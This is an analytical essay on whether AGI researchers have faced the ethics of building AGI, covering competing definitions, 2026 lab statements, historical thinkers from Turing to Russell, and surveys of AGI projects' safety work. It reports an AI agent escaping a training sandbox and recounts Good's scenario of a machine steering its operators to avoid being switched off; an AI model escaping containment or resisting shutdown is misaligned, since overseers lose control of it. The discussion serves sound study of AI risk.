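# Have researchers who pursue artificial general intelligence faced the ethics of their goal?

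## What is AGI, and what would it mean to take its consequences seriously?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Most AI is narrow, meaning that its makers build and judge it for a bounded task such as reading X-rays or playing chess. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, cite the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of narrow AI. It could beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, and maybe at multiplication, but at nothing else. An AGI could play chess, write a newspaper report on the match and prepare a tax return.

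Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A hypothetical example is a single system that does better physics than any physicist and negotiates better than any diplomat. Many writers expect superintelligence to arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which may then produce AI that is more capable still. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that the AI that starts this process need not be general. A program that is good only at AI research might be enough.

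A system's generality is separate from its ability. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser gives the pocket calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict text, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models. Most people who use the term require more than that, and some now use it to mean superintelligence.

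### Two definitions of AGI

Two common definitions sound alike and describe different machines.

One kind of definition concerns mental ability. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has loosely described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes him in a table of definitions and objections to them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, makes the idea testable. Their standard is "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it from a century of test results by finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues give AI systems similar tests. To qualify as AGI, a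 system must reach the adult's level in all of these abilities, so exceptional mathematical ability cannot make up for a bad memory.

The other definition is about work. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

A program could equal an educated adult in every mental ability but only answer questions. It would probably be AGI under the mental definition, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave it unclear whether performance on request is enough. It would not be AGI under OpenAI's definition, because it isn't autonomous and much paid work, such as nursing and plumbing, requires a body.

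A fleet of software agents and robots could do most paid work better than people do, but be unable to remember anything it learned last week without looking it up. The fleet would meet OpenAI's definition, but its poor memory would rule it out under the mental definition. Yet it would put far more people out of work than the question-answerer would.

Real systems are uneven in much the same way. The models of 2024 and 2025 did well on knowledge but badly on storing long-term memories, and so fell short of the educated adult, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. A year later the weaknesses were different. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that hardly any educated adult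 could attempt, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automated work. On ARC-AGI-3, where the model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, its score depended heavily on the software used with it. It scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

Some people have nonetheless announced AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". The AGI Society observed that neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. When a journalist at a briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) recounts the briefing with some mockery in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Mollick (2026), in *Fable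 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more careful. He asked whether an AI was as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, admitted that this leaves out most jobs, and judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI.

OpenAI has also used a looser definition than the one in its Charter. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on the company's "About" page, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work or autonomy. This inconsistency matters ethically because companies attach promises to the term. A promise to behave differently once AGI is near commits a company to rather little if the company also decides what counts as AGI.

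### Who is trying to build it

In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues could still treat AGI research as a small field alongside the rest of AI, with its own society, journal and conference. General-purpose models have since made the two harder to separate. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in an interview that predicting the next word seems like a narrow task but requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so a model that does it well can handle an open-ended range of requests. Many specialised products now run on such models. A firm that adapts one to summarise medical records is using a general model for a narrow task, and the fees it pays help fund the next general model.

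AGI researchers have therefore become hard to identify by technique. Their stated aims are a better guide, at least for the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models. In April, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission in *Our principles* as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By November he and Brockman were writing about superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, within limits. Google DeepMind has pursued AGI since before OpenAI existed.

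Others name superintelligence, rather than AGI, as their goal. Microsoft has a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who says it will pursue a "humanist" version that serves people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Meta renamed its AI research arm to emphasize superintelligence, and founders and former staff of OpenAI have started ventures that promise "safe superintelligence".

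### What is at stake

People could lose control of a system that outsmarts them in every domain, and their future would then depend on its goals. Someone who controlled such a system could use it to attack others or seize power. Even if no one committed a crime, a few companies could gain power that many people and institutions now share. Machines that outperform people at most paid work could leave much of the population without jobs. The systems might also be able to suffer, in which case their makers would have moral obligations to them.

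Loss of control is the main reason people discuss AGI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The technical remedy is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. But alignment addresses only some of AGI's possible consequences. A perfectly aligned system would still serve an owner who wanted to rule a country, and it would replace workers just as fast as a badly aligned one, or perhaps faster, because more employers would trust it.

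### Means and ends

A researcher can spend a career trying to make AGI safe without asking whether anyone should build it. The sociologist John Evans described a similar narrowing in the earlier controversy over human genetic engineering. In *Playing God?*, Evans (2001) argued that people had stopped discussing which ends to pursue and had come to dispute only the means of reaching ends they took for granted.

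John H. Evans drew on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between substantive rationality, or reasoning about ultimate ends, and formal rationality, or reasoning about how to reach nearer ones. In Evans's account, as summarized by Wolpe (2003) in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, geneticists at first spoke openly about improving the human species. This was theologians' territory, and they raised enough public concern for legislators to consider restricting some research. The scientists retreated to the narrower claim that they only wanted to relieve suffering. They also lobbied against regulation and steered the argument towards government advisory commissions, where a new profession of bioethicists took it over. The question of whether engineering human beings was desirable dropped out of public debate.

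*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a historical study of the debates in Germany and the United States, finds the same shift after the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic research. Americans had been arguing about how far anyone should alter human nature. Within a couple of years they were arguing about regulation and whether a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. This supports Evans's claim that the subject changed, but it gives less support to Evans's account of the cause, because an urgent safety problem can crowd out a larger question without anyone manoeuvring to make that happen. The public had not forgotten the larger question. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Paul Berg, one of its organisers, to ask for answers about the moral and political implications of genetic engineering.

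Wolpe, a bioethicist himself, admired the book but objected that Evans counted only people who argued about means as bioethicists. This definition excluded several founders of the field and guaranteed his finding that bioethicists argue about means. Wolpe also doubted that government commissions are the right place to settle ultimate ends in a liberal democracy. He would leave that to newspapers, pulpits and conversations around the watercooler. Both objections apply to AGI. Anyone who judges its researchers should not use a definition that excludes the thoughtful ones, and should look beyond official documents for signs that researchers have thought about ethics.

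At least one sociological study of AGI ethics has since borrowed Evans's distinction, which fits the subject easily. How to test a model for dangerous abilities is a question about means, whereas the questions about ends include whether to build a machine that can replace most human work and who would be entitled to decide that. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for a global conversation on how to govern AGI systems, distribute their benefits and share access to them. All three questions presuppose that the systems will exist. A company may well have decided in good faith that they should be built before it turned to these questions, but it ought to be able to show its reasoning.

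### Five signs of engagement

Acts are easier to observe than sincerity, so a workable test of whether researchers have taken the consequences of AGI seriously is to look for five kinds of act: naming harms, studying them, limiting one's own conduct, questioning the goal, and giving those affected a say. A researcher could do all five and still conclude that AGI is worth building. Each act can also be imitated, and OpenAI's publications contain both real examples and imitations.

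Naming a harm means saying specifically what could go wrong, as Altman did in April 2026 when he wrote that extremely capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. Readers can check that claim and ask what his company is doing about it. In the same text he wrote that the future "won't be all bad or all good", which is too vague to hold him to.

Studying harms takes evidence, such as a finding that a particular product has a dangerous ability. OpenAI assessed the safety of GPT-6 Astra before people relied on it and reported a significant increase in cybersecurity capabilities, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. Two months later, the company proposed measuring progress towards superintelligence by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much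 smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI has published its own scores. Perplexity is useful for comparing models, but it does not show whether people can control them. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

A developer that limits its own conduct should have to give something up. OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If that is true, the pause is a clear example of such a limit. The best-known promise in OpenAI's Charter is a weaker example. OpenAI undertakes to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project is "value-aligned,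 safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI gives up nothing under this promise until someone decides that a rival meets the description and that AGI is close. If AGI is a "spiritual concept", it is hard to see what would oblige OpenAI to decide either.

Questioning whether to build AGI means being open to not building it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI asks why anyone should build this technology at all, given the risks, and offers two reasons, starting with its belief that the technology will lead to a much better world. A company owes the public such a justification, but giving one doesn't show that OpenAI ever considered stopping. OpenAI goes further in its November 2026 statement, saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. That makes not building it an option, but OpenAI names no level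 of risk that would lead it to choose that option.

Giving people a say is the easiest of the five to promise. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how. In April 2026 Altman wrote that democratic processes should govern key decisions about AI, again without describing one. In November, Constantin reports, the company left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and did not name anyone who would check that labs complied. People would have an actual say if a parliament or a panel of citizens could refuse permission for a training run, and the lab would then not start it.

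## What did earlier researchers say about the consequences of succeeding?

AI researchers have discussed the consequences of success since the field began. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes these lines in a timeline of early warnings that begins in 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler called for the destruction of every machine. In another 1951 broadcast, which Wilks (2019) quotes, Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought humanity would still feel "greatly humbled".

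None of this led Turing to ask whether anyone should build such machines. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) had listed objections to the idea that machines can think, including the "Heads in the Sand" objection that the consequences would be too dreadful, so people had better hope that machines can't do it. Turing replied that anyone who argued this way needed consolation more than refutation. His logic was sound, since a dreadful thing can still be possible. But dreadful consequences are a good reason not to build something, and he didn't address that version of the objection.

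### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he explained how people could lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than they are. Some checkers programs of the time learned from records of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. In principle, a programmer could work out why the machine had made its moves. But people think more slowly than machines act, so the explanation may come too late to be useful, much as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react.

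Wiener concluded that people should get a machine's purpose right before they start it. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games might sacrifice the country to win on points. Wiener also did not expect greater intelligence to make machines more obedient. He compared them to clever Greek slaves in Rome, who must often have ended up running the households of their less intelligent masters.

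He also told scientists that it was naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better, and that they should use their full imagination to examine where those powers might lead.

Wiener applied some of this to himself. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener began to write and lecture about the ethics of the new machines soon after the Second World War. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage in which he calls the moral position of contributors to cybernetics "not very comfortable". He did not think they could suppress the technology, but he thought they could explain it to the public and keep their own work in fields remote from war and exploitation. This limited his own conduct, though it was aimed more at weapons and the mistreatment of workers than at machines that might escape control.

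### Good changes his mind

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, described how machines might overtake people. If engineers could build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard, he argued, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and one with the infant Newton's for only a little more. They could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Good thought this would lead to unemployment, and to overpopulation because the machines would eliminate disease. He expected the machines to suggest solutions. Eventually, he thought, there should be only one machine, under the control of the United Nations. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

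Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is the usual source for the idea of an "intelligence explosion", an early name for recursive self-improvement. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the paper nearly always leave out both the opening claim and the proviso. A machine that will truthfully explain how to control it is already largely under control, so Good's plan assumes most of the control it needs to achieve.

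In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser quotes him as hoping that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Good also explained why switching off the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots.

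In 1998, aged 82, Good wrote a short biography of himself for an award ceremony, but nobody read it out there. Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's former assistant. In it, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected the word "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. He did not suggest that researchers should stop, presumably because he expected them to continue anyway.

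In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec revived Good's original reason for haste. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but argued that a culture has to grow more capable to survive the deadly virus or asteroid that will come sooner or later. He also noted that larger disasters happen less often, which weakens his case for rushing. If a civilisation-ending asteroid is unlikely in any given century, people can take a few decades to make the machines safe.

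### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, went further than any of them in questioning the goal. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. He called it "obscene" to substitute a computer for a person in any role that involves respect, understanding and love. He also warned against projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. His example was speech recognition, which he feared governments would use to listen in on conversations.

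Weizenbaum's argument doesn't depend on machines taking over, because it applies even to a modest program in the wrong job. He asked individual researchers to turn down projects that their colleagues found interesting. John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence, reviewed the book and called it "moralistic and incoherent". McCarthy had a point about the vagueness, because Weizenbaum relied heavily on his readers sharing his disgust. Still, Weizenbaum asked whether researchers should decline to build certain machines, a question Turing and Good had not raised when they predicted that machines would take control.

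### The AGI community and the ethics of machines

By the 1990s most AI researchers worked on narrow problems, where they could measure progress and find customers. People who still wanted to build general intelligence gradually formed a separate field. Ben Goertzel and others adopted the name "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s and held a workshop in 2006. An annual conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

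Ethics was discussed from the first conference, where Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj presented a theory of how an AGI might develop morally. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) summarises the theory, which combines Lawrence Kohlberg's psychology of moral reasoning, centred on justice, with Carol Gilligan's, centred on empathy. An AGI would begin in a "pre-ethical" stage, with erratic empathy and no consistent regard for others. At the "conventional" stage it would understand the Golden Rule and social norms. At the "mature" stage it would reason about its principles and extend its empathy to people unlike those it knew. At the "enlightened" stage it would give up the illusion of moral certainty and watch itself for lapses.

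The practical advice is that teachers should respect these stages and teach an AGI to share with its peers before teaching it about justice in the abstract. The advice is thoughtful, if machines turn out to develop anything like children. In this literature, "AGI ethics" mostly refers to the AGI's own ethics, and this account does not discuss the people who would build the machine or those who might prefer that it not be built.

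In 2012, Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, doubted that anyone could guarantee the good behaviour of a mind much more capable than a human one, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They argued that an AGI should have the capacity for every kind of ethical understanding that people have, receive a rich moral education, and pursue stable goals arranged in a hierarchy. It should improve itself slowly at first, with people closely involved. Its makers should connect it to the internet and to a wide range of humanity, and build online tools that help people with opposing views reach agreement, so that the AGI could take its values from the result. Goertzel and Pitt also recommended a community of AGIs that could correct a member that went wrong. They wanted researchers to develop the software and the ethical theory together, and to build advanced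 AGI sooner rather than later.

OpenCog had made little progress on this. Its agents in virtual worlds had goals such as maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and Goertzel and Pitt admitted that these were "not currently chosen specifically to promote friendliness". They also complained that AGI ethics got little attention from funders or individual researchers. This was their impression, and surveys of AGI projects in 2017 and 2020 later provided figures.

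### Should careful people build AGI sooner?

Goertzel and Pitt proposed building AGI sooner as a safety measure, which they themselves called somewhat ironic. They reasoned that computers, programming languages and algorithms improve regardless of what AGI researchers do, so the same design will take longer to develop now than in ten years. Slow development gives ethical theory time to keep up. If careful people wait, they argued, better tools will let others who care less about ethics rush ahead by brute force.

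The premise about tools has held up well. Developers built the large language models of the 2020s by training fairly simple designs with far more data and computing power than any project had in 2012, which is close to the brute force that Goertzel and Pitt feared.

It is much less clear that ethicists would use the extra time. Goertzel and Pitt expected money for AGI ethics to arrive only after AGI research had produced more exciting results. If they were right, hardly anyone would work on the ethics during the slow early years. They could reply, with some justification, that ethicists need real systems to study in order to develop their theories. For example, they planned for human players to teach OpenCog's game characters, and nobody can find out whether such lessons carry over to new situations without building the characters. But researchers could run this kind of experiment on an early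 prototype, without advanced AGI arriving any sooner.

The argument also assumes that early builders would not speed up everyone else. Goertzel and Pitt gave a good reason to doubt this in the same paper. They predicted an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AGI was coming and lead nations to compete eagerly to develop it. A careful team's early success could be that moment. OpenCog was also open-source, so a careless team could copy its work, as Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged.

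Last, the careful team has to stay ahead. A faster project can start later and still overtake it, and the careful team's good intentions then have little effect. OpenCog began years before the frontier labs but did not produce the systems that now lead the field.

The argument is a reasonable case for studying AGI ethics early, but a poor one for building AGI early. It may be relevant that Goertzel and Pitt were already working to build AGI, as they mentioned in their proposal. They also considered another way to control the pace, an "AGI Nanny" with the power to police humanity and prevent anyone from creating more advanced AGI too soon, but they could not say how it would come to power ethically.

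### Friendly AI and the review boards

Pressure to put safety first came mainly from the edge of the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, introduced the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AGI that acts for human benefit. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a person's, and how much of that difference its designers could choose. He argued, for instance, that people should not expect a machine to resent its low status unless someone designs it to. The Singularity Institute thought the danger was indifference, since an AI with no ill will towards anyone might take scarce resources that humans need to survive and use them for something else.

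The institute had helped to found OpenCog before it came to prefer secrecy. It disagreed with Goertzel and Pitt about how much assurance to demand. Yudkowsky wanted a proof, or a very tight argument, that an AGI would be friendly. Goertzel and Pitt objected that this would take large advances in mathematics, perhaps a formal model of the physical world, and a formal definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers had not managed to supply.

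These are serious objections to the demand for proof, but they do not show that builders may go ahead without it. Someone who believes that AGI could wipe out humanity, and that nobody can guarantee it won't, might equally conclude that researchers should not build it. Goertzel and Pitt set that option aside because they thought a worldwide ban would fail. But the failure of a ban would not oblige any particular researcher to continue.

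Goertzel and Pitt also disagreed with Yudkowsky about whose values the machine should have. He had suggested that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that everyone's wishes would converge, and preferred that people work out shared values together. They modeled this on a method of joint discussion that had helped in South Africa's transition from apartheid. Their approach would give the public a say in how an AGI behaves, which most technical proposals did not, but not in whether to build one.

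Yampolskiy and Fox wrote in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave morally, was growing quickly but "has not brought real progress". Most papers argued over which human school of ethics to install (Kantian, utilitarian or religious, for example), and most dealt with machines of roughly human intelligence or less. Yampolskiy and Fox thought rules for such machines would be worthless against one clever enough to get round them, so they wanted engineers to find ways of giving AI safe goals that would survive thousands of rounds of self-improvement.

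In the meantime, they wanted limits on research. They called narrow AI research, such as work on mail sorting or spellchecking, "certainly ethical". They considered AGI research unethical without careful safety design in advance, because it put everyone at risk and might create machines that suffer. They proposed that boards of AI experts with ethical training examine each research proposal and decide whether it could lead to AGI. If so, the response could range from supervision to a complete ban. They based this proposal on the boards that review medical experiments and the Asilomar rules on genetic research, which scientists had largely obeyed despite the temptation to get ahead by breaking them.

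Goertzel and Pitt had already raised the difficulty that nobody could say where narrow AI ends and work towards AGI begins. A workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests and reached no definite conclusions, and parts of OpenCog were useful as narrow AI. This difficulty seems manageable, since medical boards also judge borderline cases without a sharp definition. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because a board can review only what researchers submit. The boards would also consist of experts, so the people AGI would affect would still have no vote. Even so, this proposal gave somebody other than the builder the power to refuse, which none of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals did.

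### The sceptics and Russell's question

Good found it curious that people so seldom discussed the control of ultraintelligent machines outside science fiction. He added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). Many later researchers dismissed such concerns by comparing them to science fiction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Wilks, who had spent his career in AI, judged the book "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical analysis. He advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author had any hands-on experience of the technology.

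That is sensible advice about journalism, but it doesn't show that the worry is unfounded. Turing and Good had both worked on early computers, and Good had evaluated one of the first neural networks for IBM.

Others said that the problem was too remote to work on. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in machine learning, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The field's forecasting record gave him some support, since Good's predicted date of 1978 had long passed. But a remote problem can be put off only if solving it will take less time than building the machine, and nobody had an estimate of how long either would take.

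Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often overlook benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered him in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared the complaint to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because reactors might one day produce cheap electricity. They also noted that Bostrom had described enormous benefits if people succeed in controlling AI.

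Some researchers accepted the danger and carried on. The New Yorker reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that he could offer the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had raised the matter within mainstream AI long before. Near the end of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook, he and Peter Norvig asked what happens if AI researchers succeed. For years Russell did little to answer the question. In 2014 he argued that the field should change its goal from intelligence as such to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and the following January he helped launch an open letter on research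 priorities. He asked his colleagues to treat safety as part of success, as civil engineers do when they build bridges, but he did not ask them to give up building machines more intelligent than themselves.

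## How many AGI projects and papers dealt with ethics when they were counted?

Goertzel and Pitt complained in 2012 that AGI ethics got little attention. Baum made the first attempt to count in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He looked for every project in the world that was working towards AGI and found 45, in 30 countries. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues, Baum among them, searched again and found 72, in 37 countries. Both times the surveyors concluded that most projects were not active on safety. They were probably right, but the conclusion depends heavily on what one assumes about the projects that said nothing about safety.

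### Finding the projects

Baum went through 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the AGI field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, and searched Google and Google Scholar, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs. In 2020 the surveyors also used suggestions from readers and searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers publish code. Most of the projects they added were at private companies.

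Nearly all of the rise from 45 to 72 projects came from better searching. Of the 39 projects that were new to the second survey, 24 had already existed in 2017. Adding those and one that had since closed brings the 2017 total to 70. The mix of projects changed more than the total did. Between 2017 and 2020, projects at private companies rose from 32 to 39, while those at universities fell from 21 to 15, mostly because their leaders moved to other work. This shift hurts the prospects for the review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed, since such boards fit most easily into universities.

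Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, even if it had since shut down. They excluded another 39 ventures that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little work on it, and suspected that some used the term to attract attention. They also left out deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless the researchers said they were trying to build AGI, because there was too much of it to examine project by project and it would have dominated the survey. That was sensible in 2020, but it is the main reason the survey is now out of date.

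For each project, the surveyors recorded seven attributes: the type of institution, whether it published its code, any military connections, its country, its stated goals, its engagement with safety, and its size. Stuart Armstrong and others analyzed AGI races mathematically and found that the danger grows when there are more competitors, when each strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and when all are about equally capable, because skimping on safety is then more likely to decide who wins. The number of projects and their goals and sizes therefore give a rough idea of how dangerous a race might be.

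### What the projects said

Of the 72 projects counted in 2020, 38 stated humanitarian goals, such as ending poverty or disease, and 26 stated intellectual goals, either to advance knowledge or simply to achieve AGI. Only 3 stated profit as a goal, although 45 belonged at least partly to for-profit companies. A project could state several goals, and 18 stated none.

Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only explicit statements and warned that many more companies probably wanted to make money than said so. Three companies rejected profit as a goal. For the rest, the figures mainly show what AGI developers thought would sound good in public. A statement that AGI will benefit humanity is easy to make and doesn't name a harm.

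The surveyors then sorted the projects into four categories by their engagement with safety:

- **Active** projects had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- **Moderate** projects acknowledged safety issues but had no dedicated efforts.
- **Dismissive** projects argued that the concerns were wrong or misguided.
- **Unspecified** projects had not published enough for the surveyors to judge.

The 2020 survey could identify a position for 34 of the 72 projects. Its table also gives the 2017 figures, recoded by the 2020 rules.

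| Projects | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, as first surveyed | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 45 |
| 2017, with projects found later | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 | 70 |
| 2020 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 | 72 |

On the fuller count, the active share was 23% in 2017 and 25% in 2020, so hardly anything had changed.

The standard for counting a project as engaged was low. AGi3 counted as "moderate" because Peter Voss, who runs the company, mentioned "risks and dangers" in a 2015 interview. AERA, a project at Reykjavik University, counted as active because its team had written about keeping an AGI safe while it improves itself, though the team argued that certain design principles would make this easy. A project with a dedicated safety effort counted as active even if its members also called other people's concerns misguided. The 18 active projects therefore include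 some whose teams did not think the problem was very hard.

The categories cover two of the five signs of engagement, naming harms and studying them. The surveyors had no category for projects that had given something up, asked whether they should continue, or let outsiders decide anything. They came closest to recording a limit on conduct in their category for military connections. AERA openly rejected such connections, and EU funding terms restricted the Human Brain Project, a European consortium, to civil purposes. Nine projects had military connections, mostly grants for basic research. The surveyors could not tell whether the remaining 61 had any.

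### How to read silence

The 18 projects active on safety are 25% of all 72, but 53% of the 34 with a known position. The 25% figure is right for the whole group only if none of the other 38 projects worked on safety, and the 53% figure only if those 38 were active at the same rate as the 34. If all 38 worked on safety without saying so publicly, the share would be 56 of 72, or 78%. The published record is therefore compatible with any share from 25% to 78%.

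The low end is much more likely. For a majority to have been active, at least 19 of the 38 silent projects would have needed dedicated safety efforts with no public record. That is unlikely, because 30 projects in the field had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Groups that do safety work also have good reasons to mention it, such as impressing funders and recruits. Fitzgerald and colleagues allowed that some projects might have worked on safety privately, but thought the data strongly suggested widespread neglect.

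However, the count gives every project equal weight, although neglect of ethics by a large laboratory matters more than neglect by a hobbyist. The largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four largest, were working together on AGI safety research. A count weighted by staff might well have made the field look more attentive to ethics.

A project's silence on safety was also misleading in at least one case. The surveyors found no position on safety for AIXI, a mathematical design for an AI that would be as intelligent as possible if it had infinite computing power. Yet two years earlier its leader, Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, had co-written *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which lists the known safety problems with AGI and surveys research on solving them. There is little difference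 between a small academic project and its leader, though the surveyors could reply that they were coding only the project.

They did not credit AIBrain for the earlier AI safety work of its chief scientist, Steve Omohundro, because he had not done it there. This decision was easier to defend, since an employee's past interests show little about what a company does now.

Counting AIXI as engaged with safety would eliminate the academic projects' deficit relative to corporate ones. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were engaged, meaning active or moderate. Of the 13 purely academic projects, 5 (38%) were engaged, and Fitzgerald and colleagues described academic projects as relatively inattentive to safety. AIXI was one of those 13, so reclassifying it would raise the academic count to 6, or 46%.

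The projects differ a little more clearly by goal. Of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals, 11 were engaged, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectual goals. Two corrections like AIXI's among the intellectual projects would close that gap too. Some academics probably treated AGI as an intellectual puzzle and ignored its effects. The website of ACT-R, a long-running model of human cognition at Carnegie Mellon University, described only academic research and mentioned no broader impact. But the numbers are too small to show that universities were worse than companies.

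### Eighty-one works on AGI ethics

Counts of the literature from the same period vary widely, depending on what the researchers counted. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues searched three databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed journal articles on the risks of AGI and found only 16 that met their criteria. Half were philosophical discussions, and five used some form of modelling, such as diagrams of how a catastrophe might happen. Only three specified the kind of AGI or what it would be used for. The total is low partly because the search excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where AI researchers publish much of their work.

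A sociologist searched more widely and found 81 works on the ethics of AGI, in the study mentioned earlier that used John Evans's distinction between means and ends. The sociologist compared technical authors with philosophers and scholars in neighbouring fields, including theology and anthropology.

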